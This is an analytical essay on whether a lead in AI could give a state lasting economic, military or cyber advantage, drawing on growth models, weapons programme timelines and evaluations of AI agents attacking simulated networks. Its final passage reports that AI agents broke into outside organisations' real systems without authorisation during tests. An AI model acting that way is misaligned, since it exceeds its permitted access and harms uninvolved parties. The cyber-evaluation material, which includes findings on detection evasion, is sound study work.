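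The model also leaves out important features of a real rivalry by assuming that AI can do every job a person can, that the leader keeps control of it, and that no new alliances form. Sytsma shows that a lead can still grow if AI only partly replaces people, but in that case wider use of AI raises output less while people still do most of the work. He adds that even a decisive economic advantage wouldn't by itself let the leader force others to obey.

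### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson considers a more extreme outcome in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), in which the leading country in AI comes to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone.

When all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all work, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. Growth would become faster as the economy became larger. His illustration uses the equation

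Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is then k times its current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies this to two countries that start by growing at 6 and 3 percent a year (k = 0.03).

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
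| 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 16 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 |

The larger country's output becomes infinite before year 17, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to dominate in this way. He expects physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, though that depends on how quickly machines can build machines. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

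Trade weakens the argument considerably. If countries trade freely, the size of the trading bloc determines how fast each member grows. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to be sure of staying ahead.

Davidson thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he writes that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is 25 percent and can't rise eightfold, so the comparison works only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio would rise from 25 to 75 to 200 to 75, which is a 73 percent share. But Britain began with a much smaller share, and growing eightfold is easier from a small base. It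 seems more relevant that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs. The United States could not make the most advanced chips alone until it recreated the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have the largest economy, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It could also cut trade gradually, or threaten to cut it to get better terms.

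Davidson also considers whether fear of setting a precedent would deter a bloc. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He doubts that this risk would stop them, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government can prevent its own regions from breaking away.

### Why technology might spread anyway

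The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology diffuses. The leader has to discover new technologies, whereas others can copy them, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 included a graph showing that performance improved when the model had more computing power to work through a problem. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Chips, phones and robots are even harder to keep secret, since a rival can buy one and take it apart.

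The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. If German workers could use American AI to build better robots in existing German factories, American companies would compete to sell it to them. The robots and the factories for the next generation would then be in Germany. Industrial capacity matters here because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. AI makes them more valuable, and an American company that refuses to sell to them loses the business.

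Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if its government made a large, coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading. This effort would reduce the country's income in the short term and conflict with values such as free trade. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AIs might also do it.

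He mentions that a state could make even a temporary lead permanent by taking control of energy and materials in space while it was far ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so these resources could preserve the state's advantage after others had copied its technology. It is unclear whether the state could take more than its existing share, particularly since its rivals would see what was at stake.

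Davidson sets aside the possibility that rivals would attack before falling too far behind. This is a large gap in the argument, because a state that expects to end up producing only 1 percent of world output has a strong reason to attack early.

### How quickly rivals catch up today

Some of the best evidence on how AI capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared them with closed models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). Most of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so the lag is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States in AI.

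From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model lagged the best available model by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For each day, the lag runs from the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better than that day's top open model. The average is six months if the open model has to have the higher score outright. The average lag had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

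For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. The scores are uncertain by several points, so under the looser test Kimi K2.6 could count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro.

Other measurements give broadly similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and calculated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was still well ahead, with 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

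These figures probably understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies often run the open models in private tests and may run them badly. AI companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so an index of released models omits them.

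A lag of four to eight months is short compared with the time it takes to build a warship, but it seems long enough to matter in some contests. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, agents four months ahead can finish tasks about twice as long as their rivals can. If progress sped up, this advantage in ability would grow even if the lag stayed at four months.

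In Sytsma's model, the steady lag is evidence against a strongly positive λx so far, at least among released AI models. It doesn't show that λx is negative. The lag could also be steady because open developers copy quickly while closed ones pull ahead through larger budgets. Some of the copying depends on access to the closed models. Davidson points out that rivals can train on the output of models that companies sell, so the lag might grow if American companies stopped selling their best ones.

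A state can also match a rival's AI agents in quality without being able to use them as widely. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the recent open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. But a state still needs chips to run millions of copies. The technology gap between the United States and China is now much smaller than the hardware gap, so the version of Sytsma's model in which hardware is scarce is more relevant.

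### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether λx is positive depends partly on whether better AI leads to better AI research fast enough to keep the process going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study when this would happen without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

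return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of research on AI > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both estimated to have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The effect of research on AI is set at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's ECI score.

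The condition then holds if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At 9 percent, each point gained eventually leads to another 0.6 points, which lead to about 0.3 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. This is a large boost, but it depends on a continuing supply of new researchers and chips. At 15 percent, each point would lead to another whole point, and the gains would continue indefinitely.

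The estimate of 9 percent is rising, and the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure, and all else equal, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so the acceleration would already sustain itself. A faster rise in research effort would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort may now be more than tripling each year. The evidence favours the view that the acceleration does not yet sustain itself, but the margin is small enough that a single better measurement could erase it.

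Direct evidence on productivity is mixed. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a multiple of about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. On research benchmarks, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complicated debugging.

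The compute needed for experiments could limit how fast agents improve AI, even if they became excellent programmers. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A million agents with ideas for better algorithms would have to share the chips needed to test those ideas. This is another reason a lead in hardware might last longer than a lead in models.

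An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times more efficient would make the whole process about 1.8 times more efficient, and even reducing its compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check.

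For the same reason, progress could become much faster in some fields than in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Agents might become far better at writing efficient code without becoming much better at running a factory or judging whether a new weapon will work. A state that gained from such an acceleration would probably see its lead grow first in software, including cyber operations, and might wait years for any effect on its shipyards.

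## How quickly machine research can become fielded weapons

In the United States, a major new weapon usually takes more than a decade to reach soldiers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. According to its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 large programmes that have already delivered a weapon took 11 years on average, measured from the start of the programme until the first units could operate and maintain the weapon. Another 17 that have yet to deliver are expected to take more than 12 years.

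### The steps from idea to use

The table lists the main steps, what agents can help with today, and what each step still has to wait for.

| Step | Where agents can help | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Reading papers, analysing data, proposing experiments | Laboratories, materials, measurements |
| Design | Calculations, drawings, software | Decisions about what the weapon must do |
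| Prototype | Finding parts, programming machine tools | Workshops and suppliers |
| Testing | Simulations, test plans, analysis of results | Test ranges, wind tunnels, flights |
| Production | Schedules, fault detection | Factories, materials, electricity, workers |
| Training and deployment | Manuals, simulated exercises | Soldiers' time, transport, bases |

GAO starts counting when a programme officially begins, so its 11-year figure excludes much of the scientific research. The later steps also overlap, and engineers return to the design after a failed test.

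### How much time faster design saves

Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop. Design takes three years, prototypes one, testing three, production of the first batch two, and training and deployment one. These figures are illustrative. If each step has an original length t and becomes s times faster, the new total is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

If agents make design ten times faster, the design stage takes 0.3 years instead of 3, but the whole programme still takes 7.3 years. The table shows what happens if simulation also halves the time for testing, or robots double the speed of production.

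| What gets faster | Length of programme |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years |
| Design, ten times | 7.3 years |
| Design, with no limit | 7 years |
| Design ten times, production twice | 6.3 years |
| Design ten times, testing twice | 5.8 years |
| All three | 4.8 years |
| Every step, ten times | 1 year |

Better agents therefore bring a small lead. A rival whose agents make design only five times faster finishes in 7.6 years, about four months later. If its factories also work twice as fast, it finishes in 6.6 years and has the weapon first.

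Agents could save more time if their designs were better as well as quicker. Suppose the programme normally needs three rounds, each with a year of design and a year of testing. If agents design ten times faster and get the weapon right in two rounds, design and testing take 2.2 years instead of six. But agents that produce ten times as many promising designs could create a long queue at the test range.

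### Why testing is hard to speed up

Testing is already a constraint on hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, because only a handful of facilities can test anything at such speeds. Bigham, an interviewee quoted by the radio station WFMD, calls testing "probably the bottleneck right now" and says that people invent things very quickly but can sort the good ideas from the bad only by testing them.

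The US Army and Navy are jointly developing a hypersonic missile. After trouble in early flight tests, both had to halt production until it flew successfully, DefenseScoop reports, and the Army's version arrived more than two years late. The Navy has delayed its first shipboard flight tests from 2025 to 2027, and GAO found that production was well below the goal of 12 missiles a year. The Pentagon told Fox News that it is upgrading its test facilities and setting up new ones, which should help whether or not AI agents design the missiles.

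Simulation could replace some of these tests, but the Pentagon is a long way from relying on it. Of 48 programmes that GAO asked, only four had started or planned to test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment. Staff of an Army air defence programme told GAO that accurate models are hard to make and slow to check. Engineers have to check a model against measurements of real hardware, so simulation will probably save more time on new versions of familiar weapons than on the revolutionary inventions that Aschenbrenner expects, whose behaviour nobody has measured.

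GAO also finds that programmes often start before their technology is ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on the Pentagon's fast track, which allows about five years, began with immature technologies. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, began with mature technologies and reached full production within five years. Agents could help by warning that a technology is not ready, but only if the government acts on the warning.

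Software can be slow to arrive too. The Pentagon spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a mostly software-based control system for GPS satellites, before the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. Agents could have written the code faster, but GAO found in 2019 that the developers did not take enough account of user feedback. According to GAO, the Army has made thousands of augmented-reality headsets for soldiers but still has no operational system after eight years and three attempts.

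### How fast a new drone can arrive

The best recent American example of speed is the FQ-44 Fury, a semi-autonomous fighter drone made by Anduril. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril launches FQ-44 Fury serial production for U.S. Air Force* reports that the company won a prototype contract in April 2024, began ground tests in April 2025, flew the drone that October and won a production contract in June 2026. Anduril calls this the fastest path from prototype to production for any fighter in more than 50 years.

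Anduril also says it went from a "clean-sheet design" to the first flight in 556 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. That puts the start in April 2024, when the company won the contract. But in 2023 Anduril had bought the firm that was developing the Fury, so some of the design work predates the contract.

Even so, 26 months from contract to production order is very fast. It is not directly comparable with GAO's 11 years, because an order comes well before a unit is ready to fight. Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force just greenlit two robot fighter jets* reports that the Air Force wants more than 150 such drones by the end of the decade. The Fury took 18 months to fly, but building the fleet will take about four more years. The planned total includes the FQ-42, a competing drone from General Atomics that the Air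 Force ordered at the same time. General Atomics had to pause testing of the FQ-42 after one crashed, according to TWZ.

AI agents could not have shortened the Fury's 26-month programme by much more than ten months. Even if the whole year before ground testing had been design work, and agents had done it ten times faster, the programme would have taken about 15 months. The other 14 months or so went on ground tests, flight tests and the Air Force's decision.

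Anduril's head of engineering for the Fury drone attributes the project's speed to a simple design that is easy to manufacture. If he is right, a state might get new weapons sooner by asking for simpler ones than by running more AI agents. Anduril also built a factory while testing the drone. When the first Fury built in Ohio came off the line in July 2026, the company said the factory had not existed 557 days earlier (The Aviationist, 2026).

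### What becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues that expert human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every stage of weapons development. If AGI makes intelligence plentiful, he expects physical laboratories, production lines, test ranges and combat data to become the scarce inputs. The states that have already invested in these would benefit most.

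Lavelle includes combat data because designers can easily solve the wrong problem. In the Second World War, pilots of the P-51 Mustang reported poor range and poor performance at altitude. Engineers gave it a different engine, and it became one of the most successful fighters of the war. Lavelle wants satellite links to send all the data from a two-hour flight or a two-week submarine mission to an American data centre within seconds. However, an army that depended on such links would give its enemy an obvious target.

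He also wants the Pentagon to order large, steady quantities of cheaper weapons with short lives, and to pay for them partly by spending less on maintenance. Factories would then keep running and could switch to better designs as they arrived. He would build drones even before their software is good enough, because software is easier to replace. A state could then fill its warehouses with drones whose sensors or motors don't suit the new software.

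Lavelle seems to overstate how much AGI could speed up military innovation when he suggests it could shorten the whole process from decades to weeks. By his own account, the work would still have to pass through laboratories, test ranges and factories. To produce a new missile in weeks, each of these stages would have to take only days. Weeks are more plausible for a software update to a drone that soldiers already have.

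The argument is also strongest if both sides have good agents. If only one does, its rival still lacks machine intelligence, and the leader may get much more out of each laboratory. Open models make such a gap less likely, though the rival also needs enough chips to run them.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI has made its clearest advances in fields where computers can check the work. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for old open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). An agent can test a program thousands of times a day and learn from each failure, but it cannot test a torpedo that often.

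AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, reports that, by some estimates, finding them all by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and no similar collection exists for most weapons. There are also few good measurements of how much agents speed up laboratory work, so evidence from mathematics and software is little help in predicting how soon a state could have new explosives or engines.

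*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Extra research brings diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder as a field advances and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both effects, the paper estimates that a century of progress in ten years would require about 1,000 times as much research effort by the end of the decade.

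The paper raises the necessary growth in research effort to 10,000-fold because experiments and equipment would slow research. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, a thousand times more than necessary. Agents could then spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and could also reuse old data and run simulations.

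The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of the calculation. It assumes that ten times more thinking can make up for slow physical work, but nobody has measured whether it can. In the example of the ten-year weapon, even if design took no time, the other steps would take seven years. The paper also averages progress across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computing can offset slow progress elsewhere. This is reasonable for technology as a whole, but a weapon needs all its parts, so a missile with perfect software would still be delayed until someone could build a nose cone that survives the heat.

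### If robots could build robots

The seven remaining years would shrink if machines also did the physical work. Binder calls the possible result an industrial explosion, in which, as in Davidson's argument, an economy would spend its output on robots and machines that build more of them.

Binder estimates the speed of this process from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Companion data show how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. These two sources are enough to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which sets out the method in detail, finds similar rates for other rich countries.

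Suppose factories worth $100 billion produce another $100 billion of factories and machines in a year, after paying for materials and repairs. If nobody consumes any of this output, the total value of the factories and machines doubles. The American economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Binder's doubling times vary with his assumptions:

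| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, no construction delays | about 1 year |
| Construction delays included | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |

Binder assumes no new inventions, so better technology might make growth even faster. But he also assumes AGI that can do any job a person can at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to this. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood".

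A few jobs that robots can't do might also limit production. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, workers could move into those jobs from all the others, and production could still grow twentyfold. This works for jobs that people can learn quickly, but less well for inspecting the welds on a submarine, which would take an unemployed driver years to learn. The economic model in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* produces explosive growth once AI has automated 13 percent of tasks, but only because it assumes there are no such bottlenecks, which would make growth trail off.

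If the explosion did happen, it could matter more than any single weapon. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A state that doubled its output every year while its rival's output stayed the same could close even China's 50-to-one lead in commercial shipbuilding in less than six years.

However, a rival that began two years later with four times as many machines as the leader had at its start would draw level immediately. Chinese factories install about nine times as many industrial robots a year as American ones. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. The robot figures suggest that China would have a good chance of doing so if it could obtain the necessary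 AI soon after the leader.

### What robots can do now

General-purpose robots are still far from running a weapons factory. UBTech, a large Chinese manufacturer, says its humanoid robots are half as efficient as people and hopes to reach 80 percent by 2027, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*. Epoch AI finds that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task.

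Robots that work more slowly than people can still be economical. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night at human speed could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a person who costs $30 an hour. At a third of human speed it would take 18 weeks, and at a tenth a little more than a year. These figures exclude electricity and repairs.

Epoch AI considers transfer a bigger problem. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place, and few show it handling new objects or tasks. Such a robot may be useful in a factory that makes the same shell for ten years, but it is much less suited to the flexible factory Lavelle wants, which would switch designs whenever AI agents found a better one.

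Robot production has also grown more slowly than some manufacturers hoped. Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was still installing its first production lines, and that Elon Musk told investors no Tesla product had been harder to scale up. But it also describes good evidence that a two-legged robot can do useful work on a real production line for a sustained period.

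Chinese companies sold nearly 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. Both countries' sales are small. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. The research firm Omdia expects yearly humanoid shipments to reach only 2.6 million by 2035, according to VnExpress. Binder's forecast starts from the arrival of AGI and counts robots of every shape, which explains much of the difference.

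*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers what would happen if robots learned to do most manual work in the next few years. Companies could copy the software at once, but robot production would still depend on how fast they could build factories and obtain components.

### Electricity and chips

Binder expects electricity generation to grow relatively slowly at first because power stations take a lot of equipment to build. He estimates that generation would take about four years to double from today's level and another two to double again. During the first four years, data centres, robot factories and weapons factories would have to share at most twice today's supply. A state that already had spare power could expand all of them sooner.

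AI training would reach the same limit a little later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before power and other inputs constrain them. The paper reports that these runs grow by a factor of 4.5 each year, and at that rate they would reach the limit in about six years.

Robots also need chips, as do the agents that design weapons and the simulations that test them. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. The estimate covers a shock to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war there would probably leave both countries short of chips just as they tried to replace lost weapons, and China would have more trouble finding substitutes.

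## What AI agents can achieve through cyberattack alone

Cyberattack avoids most of the delays that factories, test ranges and electricity cause, so if a lead in AI agents can bring a strategic advantage without ships or factories, it should do so first through cyberattack.

Cyberattacks can steal information, interrupt services or damage machinery. Theft has already brought states lasting benefits. Just Security, a journal on law and national security, cites a 2015 breach in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside US government networks and took the security clearance files of millions of employees and contractors. But stealing information doesn't stop an army, so cyberattacks can replace military force only by interrupting services or damaging machinery.

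### Why past attacks fell short

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that states have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have almost always used them tactically. A tactical attack helps with one task, such as silencing a radio network for a day. A strategic attack has effects broad and lasting enough to change what a rival is able or willing to do.

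Sulmeyer gives three reasons why strategic cyberattacks have been so rare. Attackers could not confidently predict what their operations would do. Complicated secrecy rules got in their way, presumably because a general planning a campaign may not be allowed to know what the hackers could contribute. And no state had enough of the experts that sophisticated attacks require. He thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most and expects AI to relieve it more than the other two problems.

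A sophisticated cyberattack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If one attack takes 5,000 hours, a state with 500 people who can each do this work for 2,000 hours a year can prepare 200 attacks a year. To launch all 200 on the same morning, it has to keep the earliest ones ready for months while its targets replace software and change passwords.

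Agents would relieve this shortage because a state can run as many copies of a good agent as its chips allow. They would help less with prediction, because an agent could rehearse an attack on a copy of the rival's network only after somebody had learned what that network contains. Agents would probably do least about secrecy, since governments write the secrecy rules.

### How well this explains known operations

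Russia's attacks on Ukraine fit Sulmeyer's account fairly well, though a shortage of experts does not explain all of them. In 2015 and 2016 Russian hackers cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, but the power came back within hours. In 2017 Russia released NotPetya, malicious software that made computers unusable. It spread from Ukrainian businesses to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to Withers. Russia had failed to predict or control where NotPetya would go, and more experts would not necessarily have helped, because the software copied itself without them.

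Withers concludes that cyberattacks played a relatively modest part in Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although many people had expected them to be decisive. Just before the invasion, Russian hackers knocked out tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian army used. Russia had time to prepare that attack, but once its plan for a quick victory failed, it needed to attack new targets at short notice. A missile crew can switch to a new power station far more quickly than hackers can find a way into one. This is the best evidence that human labour limited what Russia could do through cyberattack. But Ukraine also defended itself well, with help from Western technology companies, so if Russia had used more experts, they might have met more resistance.

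The Stuxnet attack on Iran came closer to replacing a bombing raid. It ruined roughly 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant around 2010. The attackers needed years of work and detailed knowledge of the plant, and Iran later installed many more centrifuges than it had lost. Stuxnet was one of the most successful cyberattacks in history, but it only delayed Iran's enrichment program. The United States and Israel, which most experts hold responsible for Stuxnet, bombed the same site in June 2025.

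### How agents perform on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and lets agents attack them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described results on a range called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

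AISI also gave Mythos Preview shorter puzzles, in which it had to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. It solved 73 percent of the expert puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would have risen only from about 96 to 98 percent. But on an attack with 100 such steps, that gain would raise the chance of success from about 2 to 20 percent. This is one reason why cyber ability can seem to arrive suddenly.

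The follow-up also estimated how fast the 80 percent time horizon grows on cyber tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which it revised to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them with older ones. On the ranges it allowed 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving at that limit.

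By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this range has stronger security than the earlier ones and, unlike them, no planted route for the attacker to find. It also reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

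| Simulated network | Results published | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | none |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
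| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to crack the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, attacking 1,000 such networks would cost $168,000, far less than one Patriot missile. If real attacks were this cheap, they would end the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes.

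### What the simulated networks lack

Real attacks would be harder than AISI's tests. The two ranges that AISI used in the spring had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start and told it to attack. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

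Zero Energy only partly addresses this objection, because its computers have automatic protection but there are no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. According to Help Net Security, AISI turned off one of Windows' protective features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the network has no cloud services or real users. AISI also disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, although without login details.

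AI agents may be weakest at avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but 52 percent on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent on evasion, so the newer model had hardly improved at hiding even though it was much better at breaking in. This weakness matters a great deal for a state that wants to prepare hundreds of attacks secretly, because a defender who discovers one may look for the rest.

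However, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the Zero Energy simulation may be more secure than many working company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies by themselves. But he warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

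### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could do, and "Critical" is the highest level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

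In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached it, the first model the company had placed at this level. In tests with experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

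Irregular's evaluation seems to conflict with Astra's rating. It concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". A browser that millions of people use is well protected, but an attacker can study a copy of it for as long as they like, which is rarely possible with a military network. The rating is therefore good evidence that agents can find flaws in common software, but weaker evidence that they can disable an enemy's air defences.

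The public version of Astra also refuses most requests for such attacks. When OpenAI tested it by trying to trick it into helping, it refused 91.5 percent of attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals protect against criminals more than against states, because the US government might obtain a version without them and a rival could train an open-weight model to stop refusing. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best models by four to six months. A lead in cyber agents may therefore last only months.

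### What agents have done to real systems

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, according to the Indian defence research institute CAPSS (2026). The models had treated real systems as part of the test.

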